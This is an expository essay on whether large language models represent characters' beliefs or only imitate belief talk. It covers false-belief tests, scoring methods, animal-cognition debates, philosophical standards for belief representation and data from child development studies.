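# Evidence that an AI system represents beliefs rather than imitating belief talk

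## What it means to represent a belief, and how false-belief tests work

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to agents and use those states to predict or explain the agents' behaviour. Psychologists usually study one part of it, the attribution of beliefs, with short stories like this one. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look for it.

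People who go by where the marble actually is answer "the box", while people who consider what Sally believes answer "the basket", because she didn't see the marble being moved. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now routinely answer "the basket". They may do so because they represent Sally's belief internally, or because people have written many similar stories in which "basket" is the usual continuation. The problem of telling these explanations apart is older than language models and first arose in research on a chimpanzee.

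### Why the belief has to be false

The primatologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody observes mental states directly, and because attributing them yields predictions. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She was correct on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from a single problem.

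Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah was attributing a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they also listed other explanations. Sarah might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape. They could rule this out, since every tape showed all the objects. She might also have completed a sequence she knew from her own life, or picked what she would do in the actor's place.

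Three philosophers who commented on the paper, including Daniel Dennett, saw a general difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) explains. When two animals see a situation the same way, one can predict what the other will do by consulting its own view. Bloom and German (2000) give an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B searching for food. A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering B's mind at all. So correctly predicting what an agent with a true belief will do is no evidence of tracking the agent's belief rather than just the world. Predictions based on the agent's belief differ from predictions based on the world only when that belief is false.

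In an experiment Dennett proposed, the experimenter leaves the key to a "banana locker" in box A. While he is gone, "Sneaky Pete" moves the key to box B as a chimpanzee watches. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the experimenter to go to box A, even though it knows the key is in box B.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, pointed out that we can infer what an agent thinks from its behaviour only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman digging through her purse. We suppose both that she wants something, such as her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Similarly, Sally will look in the basket, where she believes the marble is, only if she wants the marble. Test stories keep the character's desire obvious so that predicting the action depends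 on identifying the belief.

### Having a belief, representing one, and talking about one

Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, and she can believe this without thinking about beliefs. A dog that digs where it buried a bone plausibly has a belief about the bone, but we don't have to assume that it knows what a belief is.

If an onlooker expects Sally to go to the basket because she thinks the marble is there, the onlooker represents Sally as having a belief. Philosophers call this metarepresentation, which means representing a representation as a representation.

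Using the word "believes" competently is yet another ability. A competent speaker can tell that "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" can be true when the basket is empty, but "Sally knows the marble is in the basket" cannot. A learner could pick up much of that contrast from the words that appear around the two verbs in ordinary writing. Conversely, Dennett's chimpanzee has no word for belief but might still represent the experimenter's belief.

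The dispute over language models and theory of mind is mainly about whether a model represents what someone believes. Whether it has beliefs of its own is a separate question. In this dispute, a belief representation is an internal state that stands for what some agent takes to be true, stays separate from what is true, and helps predict what that agent will do. A record of where the marble is fails the first condition because it doesn't stand for anyone's view of the marble's location. A system that overwrites "basket" with "box" as soon as Anne moves the marble fails the second, because it no longer keeps Sally's belief separate from the facts. A system that stores the fact that Sally thinks "basket" but doesn't use it to predict what she does next fails the third.

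### The two standard designs and their control

The Sally story is an example of the unexpected-transfer design, in which an object is moved without a character seeing it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first version for children in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 into the Sally–Anne test. Bloom and German point out that even the simple version demands a lot besides a grasp of belief: the child must follow two characters, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. They conclude that passing the test reveals much about a child's or an animal's concepts, but that failing it need not. A language model's success also needs explaining, because the model may have been trained on much of the psychology literature.

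In the unexpected-contents design, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, the child says there are sweets in it, and the experimenter opens it to reveal a pencil. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was in the tube, so the false belief is the child's own earlier one. Tests of language models usually give the false belief to a character in a story. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe one in which someone finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate".

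Both designs need a true-belief control, a matched item in which the agent knows how things stand. In the transfer story, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. In the bag story, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the plastic transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. The character's belief now matches reality. A responder that has merely learned to name the original hiding place gets the control wrong, as the table shows for the Sally story.

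| How the responder chooses | Sally is away during the move (right answer: basket) | Sally watches the move (right answer: box) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first hiding place | basket, right | basket, wrong |
| Always where the marble is | box, wrong | box, right |
| Where Sally last saw the marble | basket, right | box, right |
| Where Sally believes the marble is | basket, right | box, right |

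Each of the two blind strategies scores 50 percent on a set with equal numbers of both kinds of item. The last two rows are identical, however, and more items of the same sort will not distinguish between them.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; in Keller and Eisenmann's example, "unhappiness" splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using information from the tokens before it, so if "baseball" came earlier, the numbers for "bat" may lose information about animals. The final layer turns the result into the next-token probabilities. The numbers computed along the way, at a given layer and token position,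 are the model's activations. If a model has a state that stands for Sally's belief while it processes her story, researchers should be able to find that state in its activations.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in huge quantities of text. This procedure includes no explicit objective to represent beliefs. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human ratings of its output. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which responds to a question by trying to answer it.

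When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and read its exact probabilities and activations, whereas a closed model is available only through its owner's service. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that outsiders can hardly check whether test items were in a closed model's training data, often do not know how large the model is or how much text it was trained on, and cannot repeat an experiment once the owner withdraws the model. An earlier study of theirs relied on one closed model, text-davinci-002, which is no longer available. For the new study they used 41 open-weight models.

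### How researchers score an item

The usual method with open-weight models is to stop the story just before its last word and compare two probabilities. In the passages that Trott and colleagues use, one character puts an object in a start location, another moves it to an end location, and the text breaks off at, for example, "John looks for the book in the". Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, who work with the same passages, compute the log-odds:

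$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{START})}{p(\text{END})}$$

A positive value means the model favours the start location, which is the correct response in a false-belief item. In a true-belief control, a value of zero or below is correct.

In an invented example, Sally is away during the move, and the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.40 and "box" 0.10. The ratio is 4, so the base-2 log-odds are 2 and the item counts as correct. In the control, where Sally sees the move, "basket" gets 0.30 and "box" 0.15. The log-odds are 1, so the item counts as wrong, even though the model has correctly shifted towards the box. Trott and colleagues report two measures because a model can respond to what the character saw and still get half the items wrong. Accuracy is the share of items whose log-odds have the correct sign. Sensitivity is a reliable difference in log-odds between stories in which the character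 missed the move and stories in which the character saw it.

The ratio also leaves out the probabilities of all other words. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 give log-odds of 2 as well, so a model can get full credit even if it would most likely have continued with "kitchen".

Trott and colleagues' set contains 192 passages, made up of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions last. Each location appears exactly twice, so repeating the most recent one does not help a model. The versions also differ in whether the final sentence cues the belief explicitly ("John thinks the book is in the") or implicitly, by describing only an action ("John looks for the book in the"). The human comparison data came from 613 participants, who each read and completed one passage.

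Researchers can also give instruction-tuned models the test as a question, and with closed chatbots the written answer is often their only evidence. According to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, from the podcast neurodiving, Dennett took the idea of a false-belief test from a puppet show in 1964 and thought from early on that verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. He wanted spontaneous behaviour, such as laughter at the right moment, but a text-only model has no behaviour apart from its words.

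### Four explanations of a right answer

A model that rates "basket" as much more likely than "box" may have memorised the test item. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that a 2024 study, in which GPT-4 performed at human level on false-belief tests, used stories from earlier publications, which GPT-4's training data likely included. New stories can avoid this problem. Trott and colleagues wrote new passages for their 2023 study, but those passages have been public since, and a model with more recent training data may have been trained on them.

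A model that has never seen the story may still use a surface cue, a feature of the text that yields the right answer without any tracking of belief. The cue could be the order in which the locations are mentioned, or a familiar plot, since a character who leaves the room in this sort of story usually ends up with a false belief. Rivière and colleagues demonstrated that the verb can also be a cue. They found that "thinks" pushes models towards the start location even when the character watched the object move, perhaps because writers rarely say that someone "thinks" something when nobody doubts it.

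A model might also pass a false-belief test by tracking who did and saw what, without having a concept of belief. It would register that Sally put the marble in the basket and was away when Anne moved it, then apply the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In animal research this explanation is called behaviour-reading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how sceptics have raised it against one experiment after another, until the field reached something of an impasse. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a system that does represent beliefs needs the same information. It can't work out what Sally believes without registering that she was away. Rivière and colleagues test the tracking of some of this information separately, with endings such as "The person who moved the shovel to the van was", but success there is compatible with either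 explanation.

The remaining possibility is that the model represents Sally's belief. It uses what Sally did and saw to form a state that represents her belief that the marble is in the basket, and the prediction comes from that state. The same state should also produce other predictions, such as what she will say if Anne asks her where the marble is, or that she will be surprised to find the basket empty. A model can also use different methods for different stories, relying on memory for the Sally–Anne story itself and on a better method for a story about a shovel.

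Bennett suggested that varying the evidence can sometimes give us reason to think a subject is attributing beliefs to an agent rather than following behaviour rules. For example, the subject might see someone move the key while the agent is looking away, or sneak a box off from behind a screen. With enough variation, he argued, the subject's inferences become dauntingly complex to describe in purely behavioural terms but stay fairly simple in terms of what the agent believes. This is a good argument about a chimpanzee, which has limited experience, but a weaker one about a language model, which has billions of parameters and an enormous quantity of text from which to learn rules.

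## What separates a belief representation from a rule about behaviour or words

A rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer in both the Sally story and its control. To distinguish a system that follows this rule from one that represents Sally's belief, researchers need cases where the two would make different predictions. Such cases exist because beliefs have features the rule leaves out.

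### Five marks of representing a belief as a belief

A belief belongs to a particular agent. Suppose Tom watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away. Then Tom leaves too, and Anne moves the marble to a drawer. Sally still thinks it is in the basket, Tom thinks it is in the box, and Anne knows it is in the drawer. A system that just stores "basket" as an out-of-date location could pass the original test. Here there are two out-of-date locations, and the system has to track which one each person believes.

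A belief can also be false, in which case the believer is mistaken. Someone who only wishes or pretends that something is true makes no such mistake. For example, if Sally pretends that the marble is in the basket, an empty basket doesn't show that she was wrong. A useful test is therefore to see how she reacts when she opens the basket and finds it empty. She will be surprised and change her mind if she believed the marble was there, but she can carry on with the game if she was pretending.

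Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who commented on Premack and Woodruff's 1978 chimpanzee paper, used the word "metarepresentation" for the ability to represent the relation between a representation and what it represents. Josef Perner based an account of child development on this idea in his 1991 book *Understanding the Representational Mind*. A two-year-old who pretends that a banana is a telephone has two incompatible models of one object and keeps them apart. Perner called the second model a secondary representation, and thought the child could form it without understanding that anyone's mind represents the banana as a telephone. For metarepresentation, the child must also understand that Sally's thought is about the real marble but represents it as being somewhere it isn't.

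A language model could likewise keep a "Sally version" of the room alongside the real one without representing her belief as a belief. To represent the belief, it also has to treat the Sally version as her view of the real room, one that guides what she does, changes when she gets new evidence, and is wrong if the marble has moved. Animal researchers make a similar distinction. According to Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, most of them concede that there is little evidence of full metarepresentation in other species, but still think it worth asking whether some animals have precursors such as Perner's secondary representations.

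Beliefs produce action only in combination with desires. We can test for this by keeping the belief the same and changing what the agent wants. Say Sally traps a wasp in the basket and goes out, and the wasp gets into the box while she is away. She comes back with a slice of cake and wants to put it in the container without the wasp. She will choose the box, where the wasp now is, because she believes it is still in the basket. The rule that people go where they last saw the thing predicts that she will choose the basket.

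The same belief can come from many sources. Sally might see Anne move the marble, hear about it from Tom on the phone, or infer it from a rattle in the box. A rule about what people last saw covers only the first. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, partly vary the source of the belief in their tests of language models. Some items state the belief outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"). In others, the model has to derive it. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. All the derived beliefs depend on sight, so the items don't test beliefs that come from hearsay or inference.

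Finally, a belief is sensitive to how the believer thinks of the object. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, even though they are the same man. Philosophers call belief reports *opaque* because replacing one name with another for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. "Lois is standing next to Superman" is not opaque, because if it is true, she is also standing next to Clark Kent. If Lois urgently needs Superman and knows that Clark Kent is at his desk, a system that records only which individuals she can locate will wrongly predict that she runs to the desk. To avoid this error, the system has to store her belief under her own description of the man.

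A system might show some of these marks and lack others. For instance, it could track several characters' views about where an object is and still send Lois to the desk. It would then have part of what belief attribution involves, and describing it as having either the full concept or none of it would be misleading.

### The objection that a rule can always replace the belief

Any experiment on these marks faces an objection from research on chimpanzees. In a 2000 study by Brian Hare and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across an enclosure with some food in the open and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. The experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start, and it reliably went for the hidden food. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and can't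 see.

Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn disagreed. Their argument, now known as the "logical problem", runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody directly observes what another animal sees or believes. An observer that attributes such a state has to go by something observable, such as the direction of the other's head and eyes.
2. So whenever an observer attributes a mental state in a test, it has also registered the observable situation that prompts the attribution.
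3. That situation regularly goes with certain behaviour. An observer could learn the regularity, or be born expecting it, without any idea of a mental state.
4. In the test, this observer makes the same prediction as one that attributes the mental state.
5. The attributing observer has to register everything that the other one does and then take a further step, so assuming the further step explains nothing extra.

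They concluded that success on such a test, however elaborate, is no evidence that the animal attributes mental states. In the Hare study, the subordinate might expect dominant animals not to go for food when a barrier stands between the food and their eyes. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives another such rule, that an agent will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that assuming a theory of mind adds no explanatory power and makes the explanation no simpler, and that more experiments of the same kind won't help. Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess … a 'theory of mind'*, add that researchers don't agree on what it would mean for an animal without language to understand the concept of a mental state. Sceptics have raised the same objection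 to studies of infants.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but they are just as true of human adults, who can't directly observe each other's beliefs either. If no behaviour could ever be evidence of belief attribution, we would have no behavioural evidence that our friends attribute beliefs to others. So whether the argument succeeds depends on its other premises.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in 1998 that challenges premise 3. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles and learns that it can see through only one pair. From a distance, the pairs differ only in frame colour. The chimpanzee then watches someone else wearing each pair. It has never observed how others behave in these goggles, so it can't rely on a regularity in their behaviour, but it can reason from what it could see itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experiments with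 the same logic had positive results, in chimpanzees with coloured boxes and in ravens with peepholes. However, the philosopher Kristin Andrews had pointed out in 2005 that the chimpanzee might learn what one can *do* in each pair of goggles, without thinking about sight. A rule therefore still fits, but it is more abstract than the ones the objection began with, and it concerns what a certain experience does to any agent.

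Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, rejects the inference from "another explanation is possible" to "there is no evidence". She argues that it relies on too simple a view of how evidence supports theories, and that the data from these experiments support the mindreading hypothesis but not its rivals. I think she's right to reject that inference. A behaviour rule that someone writes after seeing the results will always fit them, so it gains support only if it also predicts new results.

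### Twelve links or seven

Premise 5 is that attributing a mental state is always an extra step. The primatologist Andrew Whiten challenged this in the 1990s by treating the attributed state as an *intervening variable*, a single state that links many kinds of evidence to many kinds of behaviour.

Suppose an observer can learn of Sally's situation in four ways. Sally put the marble in the basket herself, or watched Tom put it there, or heard from Tom that it was there, or inferred it from a rattle. The observer has to anticipate three actions: Sally will go to the basket if she wants the marble, point to it if Anne asks, and send Tom there if she is busy. With direct rules, each kind of evidence needs its own link to each action:

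$$4 \times 3 = 12$$

If the observer instead forms the state "Sally thinks it's in the basket", each kind of evidence needs one link to that state, and the state needs one link to each action:

$$4 + 3 = 7$$

With $m$ sources of evidence and $n$ actions, the rule-follower needs $m \times n$ links and the belief-attributor needs $m + n$. With one source and one action, the direct rule needs one link rather than two, which is why premise 5 looks so plausible for a single experiment. With two of each, both need four. With two sources and three actions, the belief-attributor needs five links and the rule-follower six, and the gap grows as sources or actions are added. With three actions, a fifth source would require three new links for the rule-follower and one for the belief-attributor.

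The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined when such economies count as evidence. Andrews's *Snipping or Editing?* explains his simplest case, which compares two chains from a dominant chimpanzee's behaviour to a subordinate's action. In the first, the subordinate forms beliefs about the dominant's behaviour, then about the dominant's mind, and then acts. The second leaves out the beliefs about the mind. Data on how often one stimulus leads to one response can't distinguish these chains, so parsimony seems to favour the shorter one.

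An observer's errors and learning can show whether it predicts Sally's actions from one shared state or through separate links. If it uses a shared state, a single misjudgement of what Sally knows should spoil its predictions about where she will go, where she will point and where she will send Tom. If it uses separate links, its errors on the three should be unrelated once we hold the evidence fixed. When an observer with a shared state discovers a new way for Sally to find things out, such as through a periscope, it should immediately apply the discovery to all three actions.

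For models that differ in both simplicity and fit, Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, turns to a criterion from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

$$\text{score}(M) = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the model with its adjustable numbers set to fit the data as well as possible, and $k$ is how many of those numbers it has. If each link counts as one adjustable number, the twelve-link model's penalty is five points larger than the seven-link model's. With natural logarithms, the twelve-link model scores better only if it makes the data more than about 150 times as probable as the seven-link model does ($e^5 \approx 148$). So the extra links can be worth including if the data differ enough from what a shared state would produce.

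Sober also argues that sceptics must justify their preference for simpler minds. When they presume that an animal probably lacks thoughts about thoughts until proven otherwise, they are assuming something about how common such thoughts are. That assumption needs evidence, just as the claim that a basket probably contains no apples would.

None of this proves that the intervening state is a belief attribution. A state meaning "Sally is disposed towards the basket" would also need only seven links. Penn and Povinelli accept that chimpanzees may use intervening variables but insist that these are behavioural. Deciding between the two readings means returning to the marks of belief. For example, a disposition towards the basket doesn't explain why Sally avoids it when she thinks there is a wasp inside.

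Akaike's criterion also estimates how well a model will predict new data, and Sober stresses that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. The seven-link description could therefore be the most useful one for an animal that actually has twelve links. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argues that Sober's approach doesn't answer the logical problem, but that applying the same criteria to the *chimpanzee's own* models of behaviour does, and that it reveals an adaptive advantage of mindreading. If a simpler model would help an animal predict others better, evolution or learning might favour animals that use one.

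For language models, the same argument would concern training. These models have room for far more than twelve links, so lack of space doesn't force them to be economical, but training sometimes produces compact solutions anyway. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which a model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The model first memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later it learned a general method and dropped the memorised answers. This shows that a network can replace a list of cases with a shared computation, but not that it will do so for beliefs, since clock arithmetic has one short exact rule and human behaviour doesn't.

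### Rules about belief talk

A language model receives only text about Sally, so the objection has a second form. The model could be following a rule that links wording to wording, such as which word to produce after a certain kind of text. Such a rule need not involve people or where they look. Several of these rules are somewhat plausible, but each fails on a different kind of case.

| Rule about words | A passage it handles | A passage that defeats it |
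|---|---|---|
| Repeat the colour that follows "believes" | Anna believes the cup is blue | Carol sees the cup turn blue but misses the repainting, and no sentence states her belief |
| Name the colour that comes last | The believed colour comes last | The same facts with the clauses in reverse order |
| After "thinks", name the old location | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
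| People believe what a label says | A closed bag of popcorn says "chocolate" | The bag is transparent |
| Name the place where Sally last saw or put the marble | Both versions of the Sally story | Tom phones Sally about the move |

Steele and colleagues designed their questions so that the first two rules would fail. They tested a small, three-billion-parameter model on what one character thinks another character thinks. When the passage contained only one colour, so that copying it was enough, the model scored 94 percent. When the passage contained two colours, it scored 28 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from choosing between them at random, so the high score was almost no evidence that the model represented beliefs.

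A defender of the rule-based explanation can respond to each failure by extending the rule. The last rule in the table could include what people have *told* Sally. It would then need an exception for speakers whom Sally distrusts, a clause about inference, and a way to handle Lois Lane's two names for one man. It would also have to give suitable continuations for looking, pointing and avoiding. If the extended rule does all this by combining the evidence into one state for each character and then using that state, it is a belief representation, even if it is called a rule about words. If it consists of thousands of unrelated links, it should fail on combinations that are rare in text, even where it handles each element separately. The most informative test items therefore combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, such as a phone call from a known liar about an object that the listener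 wants to avoid.

A model could have a sound concept of belief and still fail a belief test, because anyone who misjudges what a character can see will get her belief wrong. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many errors on the altered tests, which include the transparent bag, to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A model may not infer from "transparent" that the character can see the popcorn. When the researchers spelled out such implications, many of the errors disappeared.

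### Interpretationism and realism

Suppose a model passes every combination that researchers can devise. Philosophers disagree about whether any question would then remain.

According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, what goes on inside the system isn't directly relevant. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this assumption helps explain what people do but not what apples do. The main rival view, which Goldstein and Levinstein call representationalism, comes from philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. It holds that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right causal role.

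These theories are about *having* beliefs, but they also have consequences for representing someone else's. Sober calls a belief about a bone first-order and a belief about someone's mental state second-order. For an interpretationist, then, a model represents Sally's belief if the best explanation of its behaviour includes a second-order belief about Sally. An interpretationist therefore can't entirely avoid the question of whether the model has beliefs of its own. A realist can set that question aside and ask whether the model contains a state that stands for Sally's belief, even if nothing in the model counts as a belief.

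The two views disagree most sharply about a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which looks up its replies in a table covering every possible sensible conversation of a certain length. Its answers about Sally would be perfect. A realist would say that it represents nobody's beliefs, while a strict interpretationist has to accept that it does or argue that its behaviour isn't of the right kind. The table would be too large to build, but the example shows why a realist isn't satisfied with good answers alone.

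An interpretationist will want correct predictions about many agents that hold up across different wordings and fit with what the model says and does elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt can change the output a great deal. They consider two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable goal such as pleasing the user might lie behind the varying answers. Both replies make answers about Sally harder to use as evidence. If each conversation involves a different agent, results are harder to pool across conversations, and if the model is saying what pleases the user, its answers may not reveal what it represents.

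Goldstein and Levinstein find more promising evidence in games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In a study by Mei and colleagues (2024), the older of two ChatGPT models made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, while the newer model's offers didn't change. Goldstein and Levinstein think behaviour like this suggests an ability to navigate environments with other agents, though they call the overall evidence inconclusive. It is weak evidence of belief attribution in particular. A player might offer more because it now considers what the responder will accept, or because a number from the earlier round influences its offer.

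A realist will want evidence about the model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss several conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, which we can adapt to Sally's case. A state that represents her belief should carry information about it, so that finding the state makes it more probable that she thinks "basket". It should help cause the model's predictions about her. Its relations to other states should mirror relations among the beliefs. And on teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents by what it was selected to do, training should have favoured the state because it tracked beliefs. This last condition may not be hard to meet, because people in stories act on their beliefs, so a model that tracks those beliefs can predict the next word better.

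Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for the realist to investigate, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and can examine them with probes and interventions. But a realist still needs behavioural evidence, because a state that correlates perfectly with Sally's belief but never affects what the model predicts about her would fail the causal condition.

### Four conditions for a model's own beliefs, and how far they carry over

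Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal state of a language model as the model's own belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on it. We can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. They look instead for a way the model internally tags claims as true or false and uses those tags to produce its output.

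*Accuracy* requires the tags to be mostly right on questions whose answers we expect the model to know. Otherwise, beliefs wouldn't explain the model's success. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because other properties coincide with truth in any given set of sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that had looked successful on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

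*Coherence* requires the tags to respect logic and meaning. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. *Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the tags to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic condition because it makes the state useful to researchers, and they acknowledge some weak evidence that current models don't meet it. *Use* requires the model to rely on the tags to produce its output. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

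Herrmann and Levinstein don't apply these conditions to beliefs that a model attributes to others, and they might not accept the extension that follows.

Accuracy still applies, but with a different standard. A state that represents Sally's belief is accurate if it matches what Sally thinks, so in a false-belief story it has to represent the wrong location for the marble. The problem of coinciding properties also carries over, since "the place Sally last saw the marble" and "the place the story mentions first" may match her belief throughout a set of stories. One property that Herrmann and Levinstein worry about mistaking for truth is "believed by most Westerners", but a state that tracks what most Westerners believe would be a discovery for someone studying belief attribution.

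Coherence carries over in part. If a model represents Sally as thinking that the marble is in the basket, it should still do so when the question changes to "Does Sally think the basket is empty?" But sentences that describe the same state of affairs can no longer be required to get the same tag. "Superman is at his desk" and "Clark Kent is at his desk" describe one state of affairs, and Lois Lane may accept only one of them. People also hold beliefs that contradict each other, and a model that made those beliefs consistent would misrepresent them. A model also needs to distinguish Sally's thinking that the marble is *not* in the box from her having no opinion about the box. The model's account of what each person believes therefore has to be consistent, but it can include beliefs that are confused or contradict each other.

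Uniformity is a stricter requirement here, because the same way of reading the state should work across agents and sources of evidence as well as across subjects. If researchers could read Sally's belief when she saw the marble but not when Tom told her about it, they would have reason to suspect that the state represents what she saw rather than what she believes. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a model might store one belief in several forms.

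The use criterion also applies to a character's beliefs, and in one respect it is easier to test there. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we often can't say how a change in a model's beliefs should affect its output, because we don't know what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief differently. In a story, we can state what Sally wants. If researchers change the model's representation of her belief from "basket" to "box", the model should predict that she will look in the box, and its answer about where the marble really is should stay the same. If both answers change, the researchers have altered something the model also uses to answer questions about reality.

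Attributed beliefs must also be stable over time, a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein leave open for a model's own beliefs. Sally's belief has to survive every event she doesn't learn about, however often Anne moves the marble, and change once she learns what happened. The four conditions also don't require a belief to have a particular owner, because they all concern a single believer, the model.

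A study can be informative without meeting all of these conditions. Steele and colleagues, for example, take no position on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and claim only to have located the causes of certain answers. Their questions are about what colour a character thinks a cup is, so they don't test whether the same state would predict what she does with the cup.

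## Verbal false-belief tests in children

Wimmer and Perner's original 1983 test is best known for the story of Maxi, a boy who leaves his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard. While he is out playing, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it.

Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two such stories, according to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57 percent of four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first location only about 20 percent of the time.

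Wimmer and Perner then continued the stories by having the character want either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. If Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard, he will send his friend there and lie to his rival by saying it is in the drawer, where it really is. Children who had correctly predicted where the character would search also correctly predicted what he would say 85 percent of the time, whatever their age. This is better evidence of belief attribution than the search question alone, because the children drew several predictions from one belief.

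In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used the Sally–Anne version to test whether autistic children have a specific difficulty with mental states. They compared autistic children with typically developing preschoolers and with children who had Down's syndrome, whose general intellectual disability was greater than the autistic children's. Besides the question about Sally, they asked two control questions, where the marble really was and where it had been at the start. Each child went through the story twice, and the second time the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket.

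| Group | Children | Average age | Average verbal mental age | Passed the belief question both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | assumed to match age | 23 (85%) |

Every child answered both control questions correctly, so the 16 autistic children who failed had followed the story. They all pointed to where the marble really was, even when it was moved to the pocket, so they weren't guessing or pointing at the box out of habit. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group have trouble representing mental states, and that low general ability doesn't explain it. But four of the 20 autistic children passed, and they weren't unusually old or able for the group.

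### How the answers change with age

By the late 1990s, the many versions of the false-belief test had produced such different results that some psychologists doubted children's performance changed sharply with age. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled the results in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. They collected 77 reports describing 178 studies, of which 143 supplied usable data from 591 groups of children or versions of the test. Their main analysis covered 362 of these, all of which tested understanding of someone else's belief and in which nearly all the children had passed the control questions.

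They related the proportion of correct answers, $p$, to age with this equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.96 + 0.09 \times \text{age in months}$$

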